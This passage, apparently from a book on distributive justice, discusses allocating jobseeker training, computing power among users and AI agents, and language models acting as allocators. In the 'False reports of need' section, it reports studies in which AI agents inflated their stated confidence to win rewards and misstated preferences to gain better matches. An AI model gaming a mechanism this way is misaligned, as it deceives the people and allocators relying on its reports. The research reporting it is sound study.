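The low group gained more from three of the four programmes. The wage subsidy figures are too high, because some employers would have hired the same people without a subsidy. When the researchers compared participants only with jobseekers who had found an unsubsidised job in the same month, the gain was 1 point in the middle group and zero in the low group. The true gains must lie between the two estimates. They are probably still larger in the low group, since without a subsidy employers are less likely to hire people with poor prospects.

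For training commissioned by the AMS, the service's assumption looks right. Eppel and colleagues note that the low group's gain was slightly larger as a percentage of its starting level, but an allocator trying to get people into work should compare how many more people end up employed. A hundred training places put between four and five more people in work if they go to the middle group, and between two and three if they go to the low group. A luck egalitarian might accept about two fewer people in work to help those with worse prospects. For the other three programmes, a luck egalitarian and someone who wants the most people in work can agree on the low group.

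These results measure gains per participant, not per euro. They also describe only the people who took part. Advisers may have picked those in the low group who seemed most likely to benefit, so the next hundred participants might gain less. But an earlier study of the long-term unemployed is consistent with these results. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2024), in *Active Labour Market Policies*, found that subsidised employment and intensive vocational training helped them most. These were largely the kinds of help the AMS planned to move to the middle group.

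Gains also varied a lot within each group, so a service aiming for the largest gain should try to predict each person's gain directly. In a Swiss study that Eppel and colleagues cite, caseworkers assigning people to programmes did about as well as random assignment would have. A statistical rule based on each person's expected gain did significantly better.

### Better predictions or more advisers

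A service that wants to help people like Greta has a different problem, which is finding them early. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, asked whether such a service should spend its money on a better algorithm or on the capacity to see more people. They used German records of 274,515 jobseekers to train a model that predicts how long a newly unemployed person will stay out of work. The training data covered people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011, and the test data covered people who lost theirs in 2015.

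About 15 per cent of jobseekers in the data were unemployed for more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If the service interviewed the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would reach 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed. Interviewing the top 25 per cent would reach 56 per cent. A lottery would reach 10 and 25 per cent, so using the predictions more than doubles how many of them the same number of interviews would reach.

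Out of 100 jobseekers, 15 will be out of work for over a year, and 25 interviews will reach only eight or nine of them. The service would need about 40 interviews to reach three-quarters of the 15. The model's predictions account for only 15% of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.15), which is typical of attempts to predict how people's lives will go.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two ways of spending money in a simplified model where outcomes and errors follow a bell curve. Let α be the share of people the service can interview and β the share it wants to find. The proportion of the worst-off that it finds is then

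*V* = Φ<sub>2</sub>(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(α), Φ<sup>−1</sup>(β); *ρ*) ÷ β

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ<sub>2</sub> is the probability that somebody falls below both cut-offs when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the square root of *R*². Setting both α and β to 15 per cent gives the following results.

| | Interview capacity | *R*² | Share of the worst-off found |
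|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 0.15 | 32.1% |
| More interviews | 25% | 0.15 | 46.9% |
| Better predictions | 15% | 0.25 | 38.5% |

Raising capacity by ten points increases the share found by 14.8 points, and raising *R*² by ten points increases it by 6.4. The ratio of these gains, which the researchers call the prediction-access ratio, is about 2.3. The service should therefore pay for more interviews unless they cost more than 2.3 times as much as the better predictions.

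The German data broadly support this. Extra capacity helped more than an equal increase in *R*², especially when few people could get an interview. Better prediction matters most when a service can predict almost nothing or almost everything. A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the worst-off jobseekers, and a caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker.

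A luck egalitarian who needs to identify disadvantage accurately should therefore usually pay for more advisers before a more complicated model. Advisers may also learn things from an interview that aren't in the records. Two people may each be out of work for 14 months, one because he turned down several reasonable jobs and the other because nobody will interview a man of 58. The model predicts the same outcome for both, but only the second is clearly a victim of brute luck. Finding this out requires personal questions, so Anderson's complaint about prying officials applies here. An adviser who asks everyone what is making it hard to find work will probably offend people less than one who asks whose fault it is.

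However, more interviews don't create more training places. The study counts a worst-off person as a success once the service has seen her, and treats interviewing somebody who didn't need it as harmless. If the service has only one place to give, it must still choose between Greta, Karim and Lena. A luck egalitarian may hesitate to give the place to Greta, since a gain of five percentage points is poor compensation for having only a 10 per cent chance of work. But she still has a claim to help, even though training does little for her. The service could look for something that works better, such as a wage subsidy, or the state could make up some of her lost income.

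This research is less useful to someone who wants to get the most people into work, because even a perfect prediction of how long people will be unemployed would not show whom training helps. To learn that, the service could allocate some training places by lottery among similar applicants and later compare the winners with the losers. When there are more applicants than places, some applicants would miss out even without a lottery.

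## Dividing computing power among users and AI agents

An employment service with one training place has to choose between jobseekers, but a data centre can give some computing power to everyone who asks. Dividing it is difficult because computing power consists of several resources, such as processors and memory, and programs need them in different proportions. An equal share of each resource therefore leaves some users with memory they can't use and others with idle processors.

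### Equal shares of what each user needs most

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed an influential solution in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). In their example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ines's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Tom's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A user's dominant resource is the one they need the largest fraction of. Ines's is memory, because each of her tasks takes two-ninths of the memory but only a ninth of the processors. Tom's is processors, because each of his tasks takes a third of the processors but only an eighteenth of the memory.

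The rule runs as many tasks as it can while keeping the two users' shares of their dominant resources equal. If Ines runs *y* tasks and Tom runs *z*, and tasks can be split, the conditions are

*y* + 3*z* ≤ 9, 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18 and 2*y*/9 = *z*/3

The solution is 3 tasks for Ines and 2 for Tom. She gets 3 processors and 12 GB of memory, and he gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so each has two-thirds of the total supply of the resource they need most. Four gigabytes stay idle because nobody could use them without another processor.

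| How they share | Ines's tasks | Tom's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a private half of the machines | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Private machines, if Ines paid for two-thirds of them | 3 | 1 |
| Dominant resource fairness, weighted by those payments | 4.15 | 1.38 |

*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) sets out the rule's guarantees. Every user does at least as well as she would with an equal private share. A rule that equalises each user's total across all resources can break this guarantee. In an example from the talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, that rule leaves one of two users with only 43 per cent of both the processors and the memory. Dominant resource fairness is also Pareto efficient and envy-free. Neither Ines nor Tom would gain by swapping machines, since she could run only half a task with his and he could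 run one with hers. No user can gain by misstating what her tasks need.

When users have paid different amounts towards the machines, Parkes and colleagues weight their dominant shares by what they paid. The guarantee then becomes that each user does at least as well as she would with the machines her own money bought. A user who paid nothing towards a resource she needs has no guarantee, and Parkes and colleagues suggest giving such users whatever the others leave.

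Without weights, the rule resembles Dworkin's equality of resources. Ines and Tom are each exactly as well off as they would be with two-thirds of the whole cluster, and Parkes and colleagues trace the idea to an older egalitarian rule by Pazner and Schmeidler. But the rule doesn't compensate a user whose research happens to need a lot of memory, and it treats her the same as one whose careless code wastes it. The weighted version is closer to libertarian entitlement, since nobody has a reason to withdraw her machines from the pool, but Nozick would let the owners divide the gains from pooling in any way they agreed on.

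These guarantees can greatly reduce the total benefit to users. Suppose 98 users need processors and memory equally, one needs only processors and one needs only memory. If each user's benefit is the fraction of her dominant resource that she can use, giving everything to the last two would produce a total of 2. Dominant resource fairness gives each of the hundred users 1/99, for a total of about 1.01. With ten resources, the total can be almost ten times lower than the maximum. Parkes and colleagues prove that any rule can do this badly if it guarantees private shares, prevents envy or removes the incentive to lie, so maximizing the total requires giving up all three.

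### Counting tokens

Companies that run language models share their GPUs, the chips that run the models, among many customers. The models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The scheduler in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) measures the service each client has received in tokens and next serves the client who has received the least. When a client joins the queue, the scheduler raises her count so that she can't monopolize the GPUs after a week away.

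This is strict equality measured in tokens, but tokens don't all cost the same. While a model writes, it keeps stored data about the text so far, called the context, in the GPU's memory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, estimate the cost of a request by how much memory it occupies and for how long. With *p* tokens of input and *d* tokens of output, the cost is

*pd* + *d*²/2

A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output uses 105,000 units. Swapping the input and output lengths raises this to 600,000, almost six times as much. The token counter used for comparison counts an output token as two input tokens, so it would count the second request as only 1.75 times the first. Clients with equal token counts therefore receive similar amounts of text but quite different amounts of hardware.

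### Measuring delay against running alone

AI agents make the problem harder. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor along the way, and a short wait at every step can add up to a long one. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure fairness by an agent's slowdown over its whole task:

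*S* = (running time on shared machines + time spent waiting) ÷ running time alone

An agent's slowdown is its total time, including waiting, divided by the time its task takes. If two agents each wait 3 minutes, one with a 1-minute task has a slowdown of 4 and one with a 20-minute task has a slowdown of 1.15. Agents with short contexts tend to have the largest slowdowns. In an experiment that mixed contexts of 16,000 and 176,000 tokens, the short-context group's slowdown was 19 to 24 per cent higher, after adjusting for load. Long contexts delayed every agent on the same GPU, and the same delay was larger relative to a short task.

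The adjustment for load matters because every task runs more slowly on a busy machine. Suppose four agents share one GPU throughout, each entitled to a quarter of it. A task that takes 10 minutes alone should then take 40. If it takes 60, *S* is 6, but the adjusted slowdown is 0.25 × 60 ÷ 10 = 1.5. A value of 1 means the agent got its fair share.

Schedulers designed for speed can greatly delay a few agents. Many keep an agent's context in memory while the agent waits for a tool, because reloading it takes time. In one test, this lowered the median adjusted slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because other agents could not get into memory at all.

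Lee and colleagues' system, Duru, estimates each agent's adjusted slowdown as it runs and serves the agents furthest behind first. If the memory allowance is full and a new agent's score has reached 1, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others. In tests on 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of adjusted slowdown by an average of 44.4 per cent, while processing 91.8 to 127.4 per cent as much work as a leading scheduler. It made delays worse in one combination, where agents were stuck behind long inputs that reordering the queue could not shorten. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of real coding traffic, 97.4 per cent of tasks finished within five times their standalone time under Duru, compared with 93.4 per cent under Nvidia's scheduler. Duru needed 76 GPUs on average and Nvidia's scheduler needed 89.

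Duru helps the worst-off agents, within a limit on lost output, rather than trying to make all slowdowns equal. This is closer to Rawls's difference principle than to strict equality. But "worst off" refers only to delay relative to a task's normal length, so an agent whose one-minute joke takes six minutes counts as worse off than one whose day-long medical simulation takes three days.

Comparing each agent with itself is also partly luck egalitarian, because it treats the length of a task as a circumstance, though often it isn't one. An agent that makes mistakes has to reason further and try again, and some of those mistakes result from vague instructions. The retries lengthen both the agent's standalone time and its actual time, so its user takes more computing power in total without appearing to exceed her share.

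### Finishing in the same order, and paying to go first

Yang and colleagues' scheduler, Justitia, uses equal sharing only to decide which agent goes first. Suppose one agent needs the whole machine for 10 minutes and another needs it for 20. If they share it equally, the first finishes after 20 minutes and the second after 30. If the first runs alone, it finishes after 10 minutes, and the second still finishes after 30.

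In tests with 300 agents, average completion time was 57.5 per cent lower than under token counting, and 92 per cent of agents finished no later. It is hard to see what the second agent or its user loses by getting nothing for ten minutes, though a strict egalitarian could object to this. A better objection is that the remaining 8 per cent of agents finished later, by up to 26 per cent, so the result is not quite the improvement for everyone seen in the example. Justitia also has to predict how much computing each agent will need. Its predictions were wrong by 53 per cent on average, though in a separate test, random errors of up to a factor of three lengthened the average completion time by only 9.5 per cent.

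Most providers also sell priority. Lee and colleagues list tiers that run from dedicated GPUs, through reserved capacity and priority service, to discounted batches that customers collect later. A libertarian will object to this no more than to Wharton's rules for its course seats. A customer who chooses the discount and waits overnight has, at worst, something like bad option luck. Selling priority is much less like rewarding desert, because paying more shows that a customer wants speed and can afford it, and a student with an urgent job may want it just as much as a bank does. A provider can also sell tiers and run a rule like Duru's within each one.

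### Payment for what each agent adds

Agents that work together also produce something to divide. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, pays each member of a team the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a coding agent can earn $40 alone, a testing agent can earn $10 alone, and together they earn $90. The coding agent adds $40 if it comes first and $80 if it comes second, so it gets $60. The testing agent adds $10 or $50 and gets $30. For two agents A and B, where *v* is what a group earns, A's payment is

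½ × [*v*(A) + *v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

This puts an exact figure on desert by contribution, but an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present. If someone adds a second, identical testing agent that brings in no extra money, the coding agent's payment rises to $66.67 and each testing agent gets $11.67. The owner of the first testing agent loses $18.33, although that agent works just as well as before. Because software is easy to copy, this kind of brute luck could be common.

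Participants can also receive a large share because others need what they control. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), an operator receives half of the value each partner adds. If it has three partners who each add $10, it gets $15 and each partner gets $5. Like Ana with her tool, the operator does contribute, but a desert theorist who cares about effort would want to know how it came to control something everybody needs.

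Calculating Shapley values for a large team is also difficult, because twenty agents can form more than a million groups and somebody has to know or estimate what each group would earn. In *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the method impractical for paying people who supply data to AI systems, because it would mean retraining models repeatedly and seeing private data.

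A simpler proposal gives contributors computing quotas in proportion to the value of their data, calculated as a novelty score from 0 to 1 times ln(1 + the number of records). Ten entirely new records score 2.40, while 1,000 records of a familiar kind, with a novelty score of 0.5, score 3.45, so a hundred times as many records earn only 44 per cent more computing. This limits the advantage of large contributors, but the first people to supply a kind of data get full credit and later ones get half, even if their records are equally good. The rule also caps the quota each contributor can hold, typically according to her subscription, so those who pay more can keep more of the quota they earn.

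### Public computing time

A researcher's results also depend on her employer's machines, which are largely a matter of circumstance. Public programmes can make up for some of the difference by lending computing time, but they are usually also meant to support good science. Lee and colleagues ran part of their 2026 study on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, using public time from ACCESS, a US National Science Foundation programme. The chip maker AMD's computing programme also supported them. When ACCESS opened in 2022, it required only a short description for small requests and sent large ones to merit review.

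Suppose a university laboratory with 90,000 GPU hours a year and a college with none both apply for 10,000 hours. Reviewers will probably prefer the laboratory because it has pilot results and publications. It needed computing power to produce these, so a review of past results partly rewards earlier access. Roemer's method would compare the college only with applicants that had similar equipment.

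A good argument for merit review is that the hours are wasted if nobody at the college can use them well. But as with the jobseekers, the strongest candidate may not be the one who gains most. Without the hours, the laboratory might finish its project a month later, while the college's project might not happen at all. A programme could reserve some of its computing time for poorly equipped institutions and allocate that share by merit review, much as Chicago's schools rank applicants within each tier.

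The programme would then need proof of who is poorly equipped. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) points out that genuine documents don't show whether an applicant has submitted everything relevant. A university could prove that its own cluster is ten years old but leave out its contract with a cloud company.

### Whether an agent has a claim of its own

In a data centre, a claimant may be software. Parkes and colleagues describe the claimants as users, companies or "software programs representing them". On that view an agent, like one of Feeding America's food banks, bids or waits on behalf of somebody else, and its fair share matters only because it gives its user a fair share.

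An AI agent's hours of work seem a poor reason to say it deserves more computing power. Its user or provider pays for the electricity, and the agent gives up no free time to do the work. Its results may be excellent, but the people who built, bought and instructed it can claim credit for them. Giving an agent more computing power because it did well can still make sense on the basis of predicted outcomes, as a way to get more done.

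Someone who thinks an agent could have interests of its own might reject this. If an agent could suffer, it would have a claim not to be made to suffer, and perhaps a claim to keep running. Neither claim would entitle it to finish a task sooner than another agent. An agent's welfare would therefore support a different kind of claim from the ones schedulers now compare.

The main practical reason to divide computing power by user rather than by agent is that agents can be copied. If every agent got an equal share, a user could take nearly the whole machine by starting a thousand of them. Computer scientists call the use of many identities a Sybil attack, and *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) finds that it can succeed even when every part of a system works correctly. Duru prevents one version of this attack by giving an agent and any helpers it starts a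 single share to divide. But a user who starts three separate tasks still gets three shares, which is three-quarters of the machine if the only other user is running one task. A provider that wants to treat users equally has to give each user one share and let her divide it among her agents.

The Shapley value has a similar weakness. Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent earn $90 together and nothing alone, so each gets $45. If the testing agent's owner splits it into two programs that are both essential, each of the three programs gets $30, and that owner collects $60 for the same work.

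### False reports of need

Users can cheat a scheduler without AI. The talk on dominant resource fairness describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to teams that kept them busy enough, for example 80 per cent of the time. To reach the target, some teams ran loops that did nothing. At a cloud provider that had separate quotas for two kinds of job, users disguised one kind as the other.

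Dominant resource fairness removes the incentive to misstate a task's needs, and can do so with only a small reduction in the total allocated. In an example from *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026), a rule designed to choose the fair division with the largest total gives two users 0.571 and 0.714 of their dominant resources. If the first overstates her need for her other resource, both get 0.625. Dominant resource fairness gives each user 0.625 when both report honestly, and the total is only 3 per cent lower than the other rule gives with honest reports. The protection is weaker when allocation continues over many rounds, because a false report in one round can benefit the user in a later one.

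It also covers only the proportions in which a task uses resources, which a provider can often measure. Total need is harder to check. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) cites concerns from the US Government Accountability Office that states may have requested more medical supplies than they needed, making it harder to send supplies where need was greatest.

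Audits can help, and the division rule affects how many an allocator needs. Suppose three teams share 9 GPUs. One needs 8 and the others need 2 each. Dividing in proportion to claims gives them 6, 1.5 and 1.5. If one of the small teams also claims to need 8, its share rises from 1.5 to 4. An alternative rule gives every team the same amount, up to what it claims, so the teams get 5, 2 and 2. The same lie then raises a small team's share only from 2 to 3.5.

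*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) shows that this second rule needs the fewest audits. In this example, if the allocator takes back the extra GPUs from a team it catches lying and fines it the equivalent of 3 more, teams no longer gain by lying once the chance of an audit reaches a third, compared with 45 per cent under proportional division. But the team with the large need gets 5 GPUs instead of 6 even when everyone is honest. A luck egalitarian who thinks that team has a stronger claim has to decide whether the sixth GPU is worth the extra audits.

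A provider can also use prices. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a mechanism that charges each accepted customer the lowest bid that would have been accepted, so she gains nothing by bidding more or less than the job is worth to her. Her bid therefore reveals what she is willing to pay, which is a poor guide to need when some customers are much richer than others.

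AI agents already respond to such incentives. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed the agents' answers and evidence and asked them only to report their confidence. When the agents learned that being selected brought a reward, they raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8 per cent of those that could pass the cut-off by exaggerating did so. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), some agents misstated their preferences and got better matches at others' expense. Under a less transparent rule, lying often left agents worse off than honesty would have. Since agents lie even when it doesn't help them, a rule that makes honesty the best policy does not guarantee honest reports.

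Letting agents divide resources among themselves can also waste capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents choosing between two shared resources. Agents running one model, Haiku, all chose the same resource every time, even when told how many others were competing for it. Rules improved the result only when they determined every agent's choice.

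Applicants can exaggerate in a different way in written applications, such as those for public computing time. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study an employer that can see applicants' qualifications and work history but must rely for everything else on reports that applicants can manipulate. Generative AI makes it easy to produce a polished application for people who know how to use it. As applicants with similar records differ more in this skill, the employer learns less from their reports, until the best policy for society is to hire on records alone. A computing programme that followed the same policy would give most of its time to places that already had machines. Qian and Yu propose that the employer admit applicants with strong records directly and let some of the others compete through their reports.

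Grant-makers can also award computing time in stages. Under a rule in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026), a more confident applicant gets more at first but loses more after a bad review. In one version, an applicant who reports an 80 per cent chance of a good review gets 0.56 units, then 0.64 more if the review is good or 0.24 if it is bad. One who reports a 20 per cent chance gets 0.44, then 0.76 or 0.36. An applicant whose real chance is 80 per cent can expect 1.12 units in total either way. Misreporting neither helps nor hurts her, so the rule depends on people telling the truth when they have no reason to lie. The review still has to be fair. If the college's project is late because it has no technician to get the software running, a bad review will cut its computing time because of the same disadvantage that the grant was meant to correct.

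## Language models as allocators

Language models can allocate resources as well as receive them. An office with a small hardship fund could paste its applications into a chatbot and ask for a fair division. If the office doesn't define "fair", the answer depends on whatever the model picked up in training, whereas people chose and had to defend the weights in the lung score and the cut-offs in Austria's jobseeker model. Researchers have tried to identify the principles models use by giving them division problems and checking which principles fit their answers.

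### Equal results or the largest total

Suppose three people have to share three objects and 5 units of money, and value the objects as follows.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets object 1, the second gets object 2 and the money, and the third gets object 3, each ends up with 45. The third person then envies the first, because she values object 1 at 50. Giving her the money instead removes the envy but leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. The largest possible total is 140, but reaching it requires giving the third person both object 1 and object 3, which leaves the first person with no object.

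In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models this problem and nine others from a 2007 study of people by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In this problem, 55.1 per cent of people had chosen equal results. GPT-4o did so eight times, Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never. In a problem without money, 32.6 per cent of people chose perfect equality, but the models chose it once in 400 attempts. Most of the models' answers across the ten problems were Pareto efficient, and many were envy-free. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for people's.

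Some models did choose equality when the researchers listed a few possible divisions, mostly the ones people had chosen most often, and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem tested, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

The models' explanations suggest why the menu helped. The models often gave out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a large total but rarely finds the single division with equal results. They also sometimes compared the numbers wrongly. GPT-4o's and Claude's original answers therefore seem to reflect which divisions were easy to find more than which ones either model would choose as fair.

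*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a much larger test of GPT-4o and the same versions of Claude and Gemini, using tens of thousands of problems. In a typical problem, five people shared 15 objects. Some people valued everything more highly than others did, so giving them most of the objects produced the largest total value. The researchers asked the models for a fair allocation and did not let them write out their reasoning.

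| Allocator | Share of the largest possible total | Closeness to the envy standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of people's values | 86% | 100% |

The envy standard is the relaxed one that Budish used for allocating courses, which is met if removing one item from another person's share would end any envy of it. A score of 35 per cent means that someone values her own share at only about a third of what she thinks another person's share would be worth without one of its items. The algorithm in the last row avoids this by accepting a modestly lower total.

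As people's valuations of the objects diverged further, the models kept the total value high and let envy grow. This helps whoever gets the most out of each object, even when it disadvantages somebody who values everything less because she is ill. The models made much the same choices whether the story was about people and objects, siblings and heirlooms, or teams and machines. They came closer to the envy standard on 4,835 real problems from the website Spliddit, so the made-up problems may exaggerate the pattern.

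### Work for twelve unequal workers

A benchmark from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tested 20 somewhat newer models on a task more like the jobseekers' case. In Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned questions, one at a time, to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models of very unequal ability. A worker earned a commission for every question it received, even if it got the answer wrong, so each assignment was a benefit. The prompt asked the mayor to be both fair and efficient, and the researchers scored the result as

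(1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment

Here the Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of questions each worker received, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest questions so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
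| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, apparently because the team averaged them over 63 cases. DeepSeek-V3 did best of the models, but both simple rules beat it. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models.

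GPT-5 doesn't fit well with Shi and colleagues' description of the models as utilitarian, meaning that they put the group's output ahead of equality. It gave up more than half of the equality that the fewest-questions rule achieved, but raised the return only from 39 to 44, when 122 was available. Part of the problem was that the prompt listed each worker's scores on standard tests, and GPT-5's assignments followed those scores closely, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who trusts an impressive CV over recent work makes a similar mistake. Assigning work this way rewards neither effort nor contribution, so a desert theorist has as much reason to complain as an egalitarian.

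The top scorer also depends on the formula. If the formula used the square root of the equality term, equality would count for less, and the averages in the table would give the best-returns rule a score of about 61, DeepSeek-V3 about 42 and the fewest-questions rule about 38. No theory of justice determines which version is right, so the benchmark shows that the models did badly on one particular compromise between returns and equality, but it doesn't establish that near-equality is the best way to share out work.

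Small changes to the prompt changed the results. In ten of the models, threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality figure by an average of 0.08 and lowered the return by about 6. Claude Sonnet 4's equality figure rose by 0.23. Presenting fairness as valuable in itself raised the average by only 0.02. Limiting the models to a one-sentence explanation made most of them distribute the work less equally.

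### Judging one's own share

A model may also act for a claimant, for example by negotiating. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who judged their own shares. In each problem, four pirates divided ten objects. One pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him. This met the proportional share because it was more than a quarter of the total. Some versions asked whether the share was acceptable. Others offered a swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted declining the swap as accepting the share.

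| Share of divisions accepted | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only their own share and what was left | 80% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Saw everybody's share | 86% | 69% | 14% | 19% |
| Question: is your share acceptable? | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| Question: keep it or swap? | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |

The first two rows cover a different set of divisions from the last two, so rows can be compared only within each pair. People accepted far fewer shares when the question offered a swap. DeepSeek-R1 accepted more, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in any of these studies, changed little. Newer models did not resemble people more. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4.

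When models could see the whole division, most accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and other shares less often. This seems to reverse the earlier results, in which models tolerated a lot of envy to raise the total, but those tests used older models and had them decide other people's shares. When a model had a share of its own, it usually compared that share with a quarter of the treasure, with what the others had or with what it could gain by swapping, depending on the question.

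Every model accepted more than 80 per cent of the swaps that helped both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Most models never accepted a loss to help somebody else, though a substantial number of people did. An agent that behaved this way would find good trades for its user, but it could also turn down an imperfect share that she would have been happy with, even when no envy-free division exists.

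Another study, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), had 11 models choose among four principles of medical ethics. All of them chose justice most often, usually in the form of equal distribution rather than distribution by need. An equal share may be almost useless to a small group of patients whose disease is severe and expensive to treat.

### Applicants with unequal starts

None of these tests includes information about the claimants' childhoods. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Rosa and Owen's case. Four small open models acted as the admissions committees of 60 American colleges and judged 30,000 invented applicants, whose grades, activities and family incomes were related roughly as they are in real data. In the main test, the models could answer only "admit" or "reject".

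The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of admission when the others stayed the same.

| Difference between two otherwise similar applicants | Effect on the odds of admission |
|---|---|
| One is poor enough to have the application fee waived | Multiplied by 1.86 to 5.87 |
| One is a fifth of the applicants higher in academic record and activities | Multiplied by 2.45 to 3.83 |
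| One lives in a postcode a fifth higher by income | Multiplied by 1.03 to 1.08 |
| One went to a private school | Slightly higher |

Being the first in their family to go to college helped applicants about as much as having a fee waiver. The models therefore strongly favoured applicants with either sign of disadvantage, but also slightly favoured those from richer areas and private schools.

Both can be true because each estimate compares applicants who are alike in every other listed respect. Suppose a fee waiver multiplies the odds by 4 and each step up in postcode income multiplies them by 1.05. If an applicant without a waiver in the poorest fifth of postcodes has a 10 per cent chance, the others' chances are as follows.

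| | Poorest fifth of postcodes | Richest fifth of postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| No fee waiver | 10% | 12% |
| Fee waiver | 31% | 35% |

Poor applicants still do better overall, because many more of them have waivers. But among applicants with a waiver, those from the rich area do best.

The prompt probably contributed to this, because it instructed the models not to infer anything the application did not state. "Eligible for fee waiver" states a hardship, whereas a postcode reveals one only to a reader who knows the area. When asked for short explanations, the models mentioned first-generation status in 66.8 per cent of them and the waiver in 43.9 per cent, but school type in only 10.6 per cent and postcode in 5.1 per cent. Such explanations don't always reveal what produced a decision, but here they match the estimated effects.

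Giving the waiver more weight than the postcode is reasonable, since the waiver describes the applicant's own family. Chicago's tiers, by contrast, have the fault of helping rich families in poor areas. The small bonus for a rich postcode is harder to justify. A college might argue that a rich postcode predicts success, but Roemer's method treats postcode as a circumstance, so any bonus should go to applicants from poor postcodes. Rosa could lose out badly if her parents went to college and earn slightly too much for a waiver. These models would then give her no credit for coming from a poor school, although her score of 1250 is exceptional there.

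The share of applicants the models admitted also varied with the prompt. At moderately selective colleges, Gemma admitted 74.2 per cent of applicants, but only 33.3 per cent when the prompt gave the college's actual acceptance rate. Llama rejected nearly everybody until the researchers asked it to explain its decisions, then admitted applicants at ordinary rates. Asking for explanations also generally weakened the effects of the waiver and first-generation status. The four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that models of other sizes may behave differently.

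### Bad luck, bad choices and blame

A fee waiver is evidence of bad luck but not of choice. Lukk (2026) varied both luck and choice in *FairFund-Bench*, which had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requests gave different reasons for the same need. In one set, a tenant lost her job after months of weak sales. Another quit, hoping to find better work. A third lost his job because drinking made him miss shifts, and a fourth told the same story but had started treatment and was more than 30 days sober.

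On average, people whose problem had an outside cause got $469 more than people whose own choice had caused it, who in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Starting treatment or a similar remedy added $795. These differences are large, since an equal split among five people would give each $2,000.

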